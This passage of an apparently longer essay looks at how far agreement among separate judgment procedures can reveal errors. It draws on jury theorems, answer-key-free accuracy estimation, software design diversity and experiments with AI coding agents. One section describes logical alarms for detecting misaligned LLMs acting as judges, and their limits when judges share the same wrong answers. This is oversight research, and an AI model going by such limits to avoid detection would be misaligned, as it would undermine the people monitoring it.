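A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives a reason to add more procedures. If voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, among five 84%, and among eleven 92%. When each voter is right less than half the time, voting makes things worse. For example, a majority vote among three voters who are each right 30% of the time is right only 22% of the time.

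The shared flaw limits this improvement. If every procedure has it, the majority is wrong on at least 20% of questions. A majority vote of three procedures is right on 77% of questions, and adding more procedures cannot raise that above 80%.

Sorting the questions into the flawed 20% and the other 80% makes the procedures' errors independent within each group, but it doesn't rescue the theorem. The theorem also requires every voter to be right more than half the time in each group, and in the flawed group the procedures are always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a general tension. Independence is plausible only after sorting cases by everything the voters have in common, such as misleading evidence, but that much sorting makes the competence assumption implausible. The article concludes that the two assumptions are almost never justified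 together. It presents a weaker theorem that allows for misleading cases, provided that high competence is at least as common as correspondingly low competence. Under that theorem, larger groups still do better, but even an enormous group can be wrong, because the evidence and influences its members share limit its accuracy.

The amount of dissent does not show whether voters are right more or less than half the time. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), a paper on looking for unknown particles in collider data, gives an identity for the majority's error rate. It equals the voters' average error rate, minus the share of votes that dissent from a correct majority, plus the share that dissent from an incorrect one. For three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, this is 30% − 14.7% + 6.3% = 21.6%. If they are each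 right 30% of the time, it is 70% − 6.3% + 14.7% = 78.4%. In both cases 21% of votes are dissenting, and finding out how many of those were right requires an answer key.

### Error rates without an answer key

With three procedures and a long list of yes/no questions, reviewers can sometimes work out error rates from agreement alone. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two procedures whose errors are independent, and let a₁₂ be the proportion of questions on which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂. Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

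(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2a₁₂ − 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns. A third procedure adds one unknown and two equations, which is enough to solve for all three error rates:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first and second procedures agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ = 0.8 and e₁ = 0.1. The same steps give error rates of 0.2 for the second procedure and 0.3 for the third.

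But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it gives error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If every procedure reversed every answer, the agreement rates would stay the same. If all the procedures have the same error rate e and every pair agrees 58% of the time, then (1 − 2e)² = 0.16, and e is either 0.3 or 0.7. The agreement rates fit both equally well, so reviewers need some other reason to believe that the procedures do better than chance.

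This kind of calculation was useful to anthropologists because a researcher who interviews people about an unfamiliar culture knows neither the correct answers nor which informants are knowledgeable. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed estimating both from the pattern of agreement. In one study they describe, Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. When he tested them again, the informants who agreed most with the others also agreed most with their own earlier answers, which he took as evidence that agreement indicated knowledge.

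In their model, an informant knows the answer with probability D and otherwise picks an option at random. Someone who knows the answer to two-thirds of ten-option questions is right 70% of the time, because one guess in ten is also correct. Two such informants agree 50% of the time, as in the first example above. For yes/no questions, D equals 1 − 2e, and Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, derived the pair formula in that notation. They assumed that a single answer key applies to everyone, that informants respond independently given the correct answer, and that all questions are equally hard. They also recognized that the data cannot distinguish the key from its complete reversal, and suggested choosing the version on which most informants do better than chance.

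These assumptions suit ethics less well than they suit the work of Romney and colleagues, who wanted to recover what a culture holds in common. If nearly everyone in a village calls a plant by the same name, that is its name there, so they can hardly all be mistaken. But if moral truth does not depend on opinion, everyone could easily share the same moral mistake.

Computer scientists have used agreement rates to assess classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) estimated accuracies to within a few percent of the true values on two real data sets. One data set came from NELL, a system that learns to categorize phrases in several ways. For example, one classifier may identify a city by a name ending in "burgh", while another relies on nearby words such as "mayor of".

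Platanios and his co-authors did not always require independent errors. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, 2015), a longer report under the same title, starts from a relation that holds for any pair of classifiers: a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂, where a₁₂ is the rate at which they agree, e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, and e₁₂ is the rate at which both err on the same question. Three classifiers have seven unknown error rates (one for each classifier, one for each pair and one for all three together) but only four agreement equations. Infinitely many solutions fit, so the method chooses the one in which the errors are as independent as possible. This can be reasonable for classifiers that use different clues. Platanios illustrates the risk with a political question that eight out of ten people answer the same way. If those eight belong to one party and the other two to another,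 the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The shared flaw can make the estimated error rate far too low. If all three procedures have it, every pair agrees on 82.5% of yes/no questions. The formula then gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.65, or an error rate of about 0.10, although the true rate is 0.30. Choosing the solution with the most independent errors does not help, because three procedures with independent errors at the lower rate would produce the same agreement rates. If a fourth procedure had the same flaw, the four would split two against two on 5.7% of questions, compared with 4.6% if their errors were independent at the lower rate. Reviewers would need well over a thousand questions to detect this difference reliably.

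A flaw that only some procedures share can be even more misleading. Suppose A and B have the flaw, C does not, and all three are still wrong 30% of the time. A and B agree on 82.5% of questions, but each agrees with C on only 58%. The formula then returns error rates of about 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.40 for C. Reviewers might discard C, the one procedure that could have exposed the flaw. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) shows mathematically that positive dependence between two judges makes both look more accurate than they are and an independent third judge look less accurate than it is.

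Agreement rates also leave out useful information. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticizes them for keeping only how often judges agree, rather than the whole pattern of answers. A judge may be reliable when the correct answer is yes but unreliable when it is no, and a single agreement rate does not separate the two cases. Keeping the full pattern helps separate them but does not reveal an error that every judge makes.

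### Alarms based on logical consistency

A more cautious method only rules out claims about accuracy that the observed answers contradict, without estimating error rates. If A and B disagree on 42% of a list of questions, at least one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates must add up to at least 42%. At least one procedure therefore has an error rate of 21% or more, whether or not their errors are independent.

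Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, developed alarms of this kind for language models that grade other models' work. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every type of answer. A program then goes through every possible split of the answer key, meaning how many questions have each correct answer, and checks whether all the judges could have met the minimum. If no split allows this, the alarm goes off. The paper claims that the alarm gives no false positives as long as the test has a valid answer key. An earlier paper, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), says that the length of the test and the amount of disagreement that counts as alarming must be decided for each application.

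*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports two graders' totals for 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders choose the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie. The benchmark's authors, counted as one grader, chose the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4 chose the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and declared 3 ties. These totals show that the graders can't both be right on more than two-thirds of each type of item, meaning those where the correct grade is the first answer, the second answer or a tie. If they were, there could be at most 4 true ties, because GPT-4 declared only 3. The first answer could be correct for at most 5 items, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times, and the second for at most 14, because the benchmark's authors chose it only 10 times. Those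 limits account for only 23 of the 25 items.

The paper's lower alarm threshold, about 46%, appears to be mistaken. If the key contained 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each type. The logic is sound, but the totals justify an alarm only for accuracy standards above two-thirds.

Corrada-Emmanuel compares these alarms to smoke alarms, which warn of a fire without locating it. The judges' alarms do not identify which judge failed, and they do not go off if all the judges agree on the same wrong answers. With the shared flaw, A and B differ on only 17.5% of yes/no questions, so the logical argument shows that at least one is wrong on 8.75% or more. This bound is correct but weak, because both are wrong on 30%. The agreement formula would give reviewers a more precise but false figure.

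An alarm may also mean that no valid answer key exists. Human experts agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build an answer key from experts' opinions should report the highest accuracy that all those experts could have, given how much they disagree. Reporting a similar upper limit for reflection procedures would be more informative than reporting only their agreement rate, but it would not show that the procedures had reached that limit.

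Answers to different questions can also conflict. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), which shares its main title with the 2014 paper, uses logical constraints between categories to help estimate accuracy. Suppose A's answer to one question is that additional happy lives are good in themselves, and B's answer to a broader question is that adding a person never makes a world better in itself. At least one of these answers is wrong. Reviewers with few questions can learn more from the answers by looking for such conflicts.

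### A handful of questions about values

Condorcet's theorem and the agreement formulas concern probabilities, which people usually estimate from many comparable cases. Humanity might put only a few large questions to its reflection procedures, and each might be unlike the others. With five yes/no questions, two procedures whose true agreement rate is 58% have a 35% chance of agreeing on two or fewer. If one pair agrees on two questions, another on three and the third on four, the formula for three procedures requires the square root of a negative number, so it gives no answer.

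Even with a hundred questions, the observed agreement rate could easily fall anywhere between 48% and 68%. If each of the three pairs agreed on 68% of the questions, the estimated error rate would be 0.20, but if each agreed on 48%, there would be no estimate. Running A a hundred times on the population question would not solve this problem. It would show how much A's answer varies by chance, but a flaw in A's design could make it return the same wrong answer every time.

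The assumption that questions are equally hard is also unrealistic. A procedure may be almost certain to condemn torture for fun but little better than a coin toss on population ethics. Suppose three procedures have an error rate of 10% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, with independent errors within each half. Their overall error rate is 30%, and every pair agrees on 66% of questions. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an error rate of only about 22%, even though no two procedures share a design flaw. *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) describes models that allow for differences in difficulty and for guessing biases. But these models have more quantities to estimate, and five questions provide very little data for doing so.

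It is also unclear what "70% accurate" means for a question that comes up only once. A might be highly accurate across all moral questions, less accurate on contested ones, and very inaccurate on questions about enormous populations, where ordinary intuitions may fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about jurors, who may be competent across criminal trials generally but not in trials where witnesses lie convincingly. Without an answer key, reviewers cannot directly tell which category matters, or whether the procedures are above or below chance in it. Batchelder and Romney could reasonably assume that most informants know something about their own culture, but the corresponding assumption about reflection procedures and moral truth is much less secure.

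A separate problem is that procedures may not err independently, since they may use the same evidence, methods or starting intuitions. Dependence is hard to detect in small samples, and even perfect knowledge of the agreement rates may not reveal it, as the case of three equally flawed procedures shows.

Reviewers can still use the two-procedure calculation for a single question if they treat its inputs as degrees of belief instead of measured frequencies. Suppose they start out 70% confident in each procedure's answer to the population question. If they think the errors are independent, agreement should raise their confidence to 84%. If they allow a 20% chance that a shared flaw has made both answers wrong, and are 87.5% confident in each answer if there is no such flaw, they still start at 70%, but agreement raises their confidence only to 74%. Divergence would rule out the shared flaw,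 which always produces matching answers, and would leave them 50% confident in each answer.

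## What makes two reflection procedures independent

In the last example, agreement between A and B raised a reviewer's confidence to 84% on the assumption that their errors were independent. The designers may assure the reviewer that the procedures are independent, but that could mean several things. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that engineers use the word profligately, both for how teams work and for how programs fail. Applied to reflection procedures, it can mean any of the following:

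- Separate authorship: the designers did not copy or consult one another.
- Different design: the procedures work in different ways, as a single mind and an assembly do.
- Different inputs: the procedures use different evidence or start from different people.
- Independent errors: one procedure's failure on a question does not change the probability that the other fails on it.

The figure of 84% is justified only if the errors are independent. Engineers have often hoped to get independent errors from the other three, reasoning that people who work differently will write different programs, and that different programs will fail on different occasions.

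Separate authorship does not guarantee independence. Suppose two teams that have never met both build A from a specification that requires giving the woman "full information". Both take this to mean written facts and leave out experiences such as raising a child. If that experience would have changed her answer, the two builds make the same mistake. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that incomplete and ambiguous specifications were the major cause of similar faults in early experiments with separately written programs.

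Procedures with different designs can also fail on the same questions. A relies on one woman and B on an assembly, but she and the assembly's members may all be unable to picture a billion lives as anything more than "a lot". Both procedures could then go wrong on any question that involves very large populations.

Giving two procedures different inputs protects against a fault in one input, but not against a mistake both make in interpreting their inputs. For example, an aircraft may measure its speed with two instruments that rely on different physical principles, which helps if one sensor breaks but not if the programs that process the two signals contain the same mistake. Similarly, A might rely on written histories and B on live witnesses, and both might still misjudge what the evidence implies for people who do not yet exist.

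These differences are also not necessary for independent errors. If one team builds two assemblies to the same design but draws their members separately, an unlucky draw in one doesn't change the chance of an unlucky draw in the other. But a false statement in their shared briefing would mislead both. Two procedures can therefore be independent for some kinds of error but not for others.

### Why separately made procedures fail on the same questions

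Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfectly separate authorship is not enough to make programs independent. Their model, written for NASA, treats each team's program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and no team's draw affects another's.

For reflection, imagine instead all the procedures that competent teams might specify. Let θ(x) be the probability that a procedure drawn at random gets question x wrong. Two separately drawn procedures both get that question wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the questions gives

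P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average error rate, and the variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between questions. If errors were independent, the probability that both procedures fail would be E[θ]², without the added Var(θ). The variance is zero only if every question that might come up is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the procedures fail together more often than independence predicts.

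Suppose each procedure's chance of error, θ, is 0.01 on half the questions and 0.19 on the other half. The average error rate is 0.10, so if the procedures' errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability 0.0100. The actual probability is (0.01² + 0.19²)/2 = 0.0181, which is 81% higher. A's failure on a question doesn't influence B, but it means there is a 95% chance that the question came from the harder half, which raises B's chance of being wrong from 10% to 18.1%.

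The effect can be much larger when most questions are easy. In an invented example, Littlewood and colleagues consider a program with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of its use and never causes a failure. The average failure rate is 0.58%. If versions failed independently, two would fail together about 3 times in 100,000, but in the model they do so 370 times in 100,000. A list of moral questions might similarly contain many that almost any procedure would get right and a few like the population question. A long record of success on the easy ones would then make joint failure look far less likely than it is.

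Adding more procedures helps less than it would if errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty for programs with an average error rate of 2 in 10,000. A designer who assumed independence would use five programs to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under their model the designer would need seventeen. In another of their examples, there are some inputs on which more than half of all possible programs fail. The failure rate of the vote is then lowest with seven programs and rises with more.

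For a single question, θ is a fixed but unknown number, and the formula still applies if E[θ] and Var(θ) describe a reviewer's beliefs about it. A reviewer who is sure that θ is 0.3 can treat the errors of A and B as independent and expect both to be wrong with probability 0.09. If she thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the probability that both are wrong is 0.13. The shared flaw is an extreme case, with a 20% chance that θ is 1 and an 80% chance that it is 0.125, which makes the probability about 0.21.

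Unrelated faults can also coincide because of how a question combines its parts. Bishop describes programs that output 1 if any of several conditions is true. A fault in calculating one condition is hidden whenever another condition is true, which is most of the time. Two programs can therefore fail on the same inputs even if their programmers made quite different mistakes.

Moral questions may behave similarly. Suppose that strong and familiar considerations settle 90% of questions, and that A and B have unrelated faults that each give the wrong answer on a fifth of the remaining 10%. Each is then wrong on 2% of all questions. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 0.04%. They are actually both wrong on 0.4%, because all their errors fall within the same 10%.

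### Methods that find different questions hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that the same questions are hard for both teams. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If a manager makes two teams use different methods, each method has its own probability of error on each question, θ_A and θ_B. The formula becomes

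P(both wrong) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same questions tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the questions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose the questions that are easy for A are hard for B, and vice versa. The probability that both are wrong is then 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019 on every question.

| Error rates of A and B, each 10% on average | First half of questions | Second half of questions | Both wrong | Share of yes/no agreements that are wrong |
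|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equally hard | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.0100 | 1.2% |
| Same questions hard for both | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0.0181 | 2.2% |
| Opposite questions hard | 0.01 and 0.19 | 0.19 and 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.2% |

Methods with opposite difficulties check each other better than independent ones would, but it is hard to know when one has found such a pair. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but that case was rather contrived, and it took dozens of programs to establish. They found a positive correlation in data from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the level of dependence and can't simply assume it. Measuring it for A and B would require an answer key and many procedures of each kind.

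A more promising approach is to look for opposite biases. Bishop mentions pairs of faults in which one program always gave 1 when it failed and the other always gave 0, so the two could never be wrong together. If A's only possible mistake on a yes/no question is a false yes, and B's is a false no, any answer they agree on is correct. Nobody could establish this perfectly for a reflection procedure, but designers may be able to predict the direction of some errors. For example, if they fear that solitary thinkers become too attached to simple theories that count every life equally, and that assemblies give too much weight to people who can vote, a yes from both A and B is more reassuring than a yes from two solitary thinkers.

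Pairing A with a procedure that has different weaknesses can increase shared errors if that procedure is wrong too often. For example, suppose a crude procedure is wrong on 50% of the questions that are easy for A and on 30% of those that are hard for A. Although the questions that are easy for A are the harder ones for this procedure, it and A are both wrong on 3.1% of questions, compared with only 1.81% for two procedures of A's kind.

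The best combination of procedures also depends on how people use the answers. Littlewood and colleagues point out that using different methods can make a two-out-of-three majority less reliable. Suppose A and B are both wrong on one tenth of a list of yes/no questions, B and C on a different tenth, and A and C on another. Each procedure is wrong on 20% of the questions, but the majority is wrong on 30%. This combination is bad for voting but ideal for detecting errors, because the three procedures are never all wrong together, so every error produces a divergence.

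### The dispute about independent models

Philosophers of science have a related debate about robustness, which means that different methods give the same result. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Schupbach, 2018, *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*). The "lies" are simple models of an ecosystem, each of which is false in some respect. Levins proposed using several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, the result probably depends on the shared assumption rather than on any one simplification.

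Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that models that share an assumption are not independent. *Robustness Analysis* recounts that they also objected to Levins's method as a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only under unusual circumstances. If every model shares an assumption that implies a result, their agreement shows that the result follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption is true.

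This objection applies to A, B and C. All three start from the values of living people and assume that more thought and information will improve their judgments. If these assumptions are enough to produce a yes on the population question, then three yeses are not three pieces of evidence for it. They would still support something like Levins's more modest conclusion, that the answer doesn't depend on whether people reflect alone, debate or bargain. That may satisfy a subjectivist who takes people's present values as the proper starting point, but a realist would want some reason to think that starting there leads to the truth.

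In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt gave a simple argument for combining methods. If each of n methods is wrong with probability p₀, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is p₀ⁿ, which falls with every method added. With p₀ = 0.3, the probability that A, B and C are all wrong is 0.027 before their answers are known. Once all three have given the same answer to a yes/no question, the probability that they are wrong is 0.027/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 7%. The argument is correct if errors are independent, but differences in difficulty between questions can be enough to make them dependent.

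### Ruling out other explanations of agreement

Schupbach argues that scientists who vary their methods are not looking for independence. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He then saw the same motion in dust from many minerals. The two experiments shared many possible sources of error, such as the water and the lighting. If Brown had learned that one of these had misled him in the pollen experiment, he should have trusted the dust experiment less. The errors of the two experiments were therefore not independent, but physicists rightly treated the two together as better evidence than two experiments with pollen.

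On Schupbach's account, a new method helps when it can distinguish the favoured explanation of earlier results from a rival that those results have not ruled out. For example, some people might have thought that a sexual drive in pollen caused its particles to move in water. Stone has no such drive, so that explanation predicts that stone dust will stay still, whereas Einstein's later explanation, that water molecules strike the particles, predicts that it will move.

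Suppose A and B have both returned yes, and reviewers are 74% confident in this answer. Their main worry is the shared flaw, which comes from books that overrate large numbers and to which they originally gave a 20% chance. They can run one more procedure. A new design whose author relied on the same books would also return the wrong answer if the flaw is present. If it returns yes, their confidence falls slightly, to 73%, because a third yes is more likely if the flaw is present than if yes is correct. Suppose they instead rebuild B with different books, and this version has a separate 12.5% chance of error whether or not the flaw affects the others. A third yes then raises their confidence to 95%, and a no lowers it to 29%.

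The rebuilt B might be the more informative choice even if it shared its voting rules, software and meeting room with the old one. C would help if reviewers instead suspected that A and B agree because people who think for a long time drift towards the most popular theory, since C's bargain reserves some influence for unpopular theories.

We can choose a method to test a rival explanation only if somebody has thought of that explanation. Brown could list the likely causes of the motion fairly easily, but the causes of moral error are much less familiar. This is a reason to include some very different procedures as well as small variations, since a large change might rule out a mistake that no one had suspected.

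Schupbach's account may not apply to models as well as it does to experiments. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that it often does not. Suppose several models of an epidemic predict that a treatment will end it. The treatment's effectiveness can't by itself explain the prediction, just as an event does not explain a news report unless the reporters were doing their job. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are adequate for this purpose, and not merely by luck. Harris concludes that the account fails for a large class of cases in which the models make incompatible assumptions about the same system.

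A realist who wants to use A, B and C as evidence faces a similar problem. Even if additional happy lives are good in themselves, that does not explain why a simulated woman would conclude that they are, unless her reflection responds to moral truth. Many critics of realism deny that it does, and showing that the procedures share no design flaw would not establish that it does.

The debate has mostly been about agreement, but Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that a result's failure to survive a change of model can sometimes be at least as valuable as its survival. If replacing B's books changes its answer from yes to no, reviewers know to examine the books, even if they don't yet know which ones are better.

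### When varied evidence confirms less

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to the rule that varied evidence is better by considering instruments that may or may not be reliable. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of working, in which case it always gives the right answer. If it is broken, it randomly gives a yes 20% of the time. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%.

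Two yeses from separate instruments raise that probability to 84%, but two from the same instrument raise it to 88%. A broken instrument would return yes twice only 4% of the time, so two yeses from one instrument are good evidence that it works. With two instruments, the reviewer needs separate evidence that each one works.

This result depends on how broken instruments behave. François Claveau (2013) replaced random errors with systematic ones and recovered the usual advantage of varied evidence, though he found other exceptions when instruments were only partly independent. If the broken instrument in the example gives the same answer every time, a second reading adds nothing, and the probability stays at 69%. A design flaw in a reflection procedure would probably cause systematic errors too, because if A's simulation leaves out something important, it will do so on every run.

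The exception could still arise for procedures from one team. Suppose a team is either competent, in which case all its procedures are right, or incompetent, in which case each returns yes 20% of the time at random. The figures are the same as before, so two yeses from this team would be better evidence than one yes from each of two such teams. But the exception requires procedures that return yes less than half the time when yes is correct, and in this example they do so only 36% of the time. If A and B are each right 70% of the time, whatever the correct answer is, reviewers should prefer separate teams.

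### Different designs and a common target

Similar procedures tend to share flaws, which is a reason to want very different designs. But the more the designs differ, the more likely they are to have different targets, and procedures with different targets can disagree without either making an error. This trade-off is the main difficulty in designing procedures to check each other.

Software engineers can usually vary how teams write a program without changing which outputs are correct, because the specification defines those. Some projects also gave teams different specifications to reduce the faults their programs had in common. Bishop warns that such specifications may not be equivalent, and says that in practice engineers would use a single good specification method unless they could prove the equivalence mathematically. No one can prove this for reflection procedures A and B, because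 nobody has a mathematical statement of what either is supposed to find.

In reflection, it is often unclear which parts of a design are methods and which belong to the target. Suppose one team tells the woman in procedure A to keep a strong intuition even if this leaves her with a complicated theory, and another tells her to prefer simple theories. The first team's version returns no and the second team's returns yes. A realist can say that the teams used different methods to find the same truth and that one method worked better. A subjectivist may say that the weight she gives to intuitions is part of her values, so the teams were asking about two different sets of values. People who disagree about metaethics will therefore disagree about whether the different answers are evidence of an error.

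When two procedures have different targets, most of their disagreements can easily be false alarms, in which neither has made an error. Suppose each procedure finds the correct answer for its own target on 90% of yes/no questions, with independent errors, but the correct answers differ on 30% of the questions. The procedures then disagree on about 37% of questions, and 65% of those disagreements are false alarms. Agreement also becomes ambiguous, because where the correct answers differ, the procedures agree only if one of them is wrong.

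Designers can sometimes vary the method while keeping the target fixed if they write the target down first. For example, they could define the target as the share of the population that would answer yes after a year of debate with accurate evidence. One team could simulate the whole debate. Another could hold real assemblies for a few weeks and estimate how opinions would continue to change, and a third could predict each person's final view from interviews. These methods have very different weaknesses, but all three estimate the same quantity. If two teams reported about 70% and the third reported 35%, at least one estimate would be badly wrong.

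Comparing procedures that share a definition of their target can't reveal a mistake in that definition, such as allowing too little time for debate, because they all have the same mistake. A realist can test the definition by comparing these procedures with ones built on other definitions, since they all aim at the same moral truth. A subjectivist can make the same comparison, but needs some other reason to call one of the definitions mistaken.

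Sorting the design choices before running the procedures would help. For each choice, the designers could ask whether they would call one of the answers mistaken if that choice changed the result. They would probably say yes about the simulation software or the translation of a briefing, so teams can vary these freely. The rule for combining votes probably wouldn't pass this test, because it is part of the target. The order in which people hear the arguments is harder to classify, because there may be no correct order. Designers who answer these questions only after seeing a divergence may be tempted to explain away an unwelcome result by saying that the targets were different.

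Sorting the choices may also show that some procedures cannot check each other as designed. Even if A and C both concern the same woman, A produces her best guess and C produces a compromise between theories. The designers would have to decide which of these they want, then redesign the other procedure to produce it too. That would make A and C more alike and give them more ways to share a flaw.

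## Experiments on shared errors in separately built programs and AI models

Nobody can count how often A, B and C would share an error, because the questions they answer have no answer key. To measure shared errors in computer programs, engineers give one specification to many programmers working separately, run the resulting programs on the same inputs, and check every output against a program they trust. AI researchers similarly give the same exam questions to many language models.

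### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

By the mid-1980s, some aircraft and railways relied on pairs of separately written programs. Two earlier experiments had counted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, so they could not have found a mistake that both programs made. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested directly whether such programs fail independently.

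Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and agreed not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The experiment produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from California.

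Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed at once on two of them.

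To measure how surprising this was, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the number of tests on which at least two programs failed, n is the number of tests, and P is the probability of such a test if failures are independent. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The result was 100.51.

The programmers had made 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. One shared fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at one end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 tests, including all 37 that another failed on.

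Programs that share a fault do not always fail on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the programs rounded their figures. Each program failed between 71 and 206 tests because of this fault, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

These results were less discouraging for error detection than for extreme reliability. The failure counts imply that, on average, two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13 tests in a million, while exactly one of them failed on about 1,380. Comparing their outputs would have exposed about 99% of the tests on which either was wrong. If the programs had failed independently, both would have failed on only about 0.4 tests in a million, so missed errors could have been about 36 times as common as independence would predict,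 though still rare.

Some pairs did much worse than that average. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of them too. If their wrong outputs also matched, comparing the two would never have revealed an error in the Virginia program. The average also depends on the programs being right more than 99.9% of the time, and nobody has grounds to expect that accuracy from a reflection procedure on population ethics.

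### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that they had not found the same problem in their own experiments. In one UCLA study, the teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

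Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their result. They said the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. Some of their own programs had failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the code. A NASA-led group that included Kelly tested 20 other programs for independence and also rejected it. On program quality, the average failure rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment was 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they acknowledged that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

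The critics also thought that a six-page specification left too little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that it was short because they had deliberately left out advice on how to write the program. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, so its programs were bound to resemble each other. Designers of reflection procedures face the same trade-off between comparable outputs and different methods.

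Joseph's objection matters more for error detection. He pointed out that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that cannot produce the right output has failed, whatever the reason. That standard is right for a missile interceptor, but someone comparing A with B only wants a warning, which two different wrong answers provide. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the errors that agreement could have hidden.

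Knight and Leveson claimed only that programs did not fail independently on the one problem they had studied. Later evidence supports their critics more than the exchange suggests. In a 2005 experiment, Cai and others found that better training, stable specifications and a cleaner process can greatly reduce joint failures, according to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026).

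### The same specification forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then repeated the million-test comparison, using a new reference program.

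| | 1986, students | 2026, AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million tests | about 700 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs again failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Twenty-one programs failed at least one test, which makes 210 possible pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests, and 87 of the 121 paired programs from different agent systems. Changing the programming language also did not reduce shared failures much.

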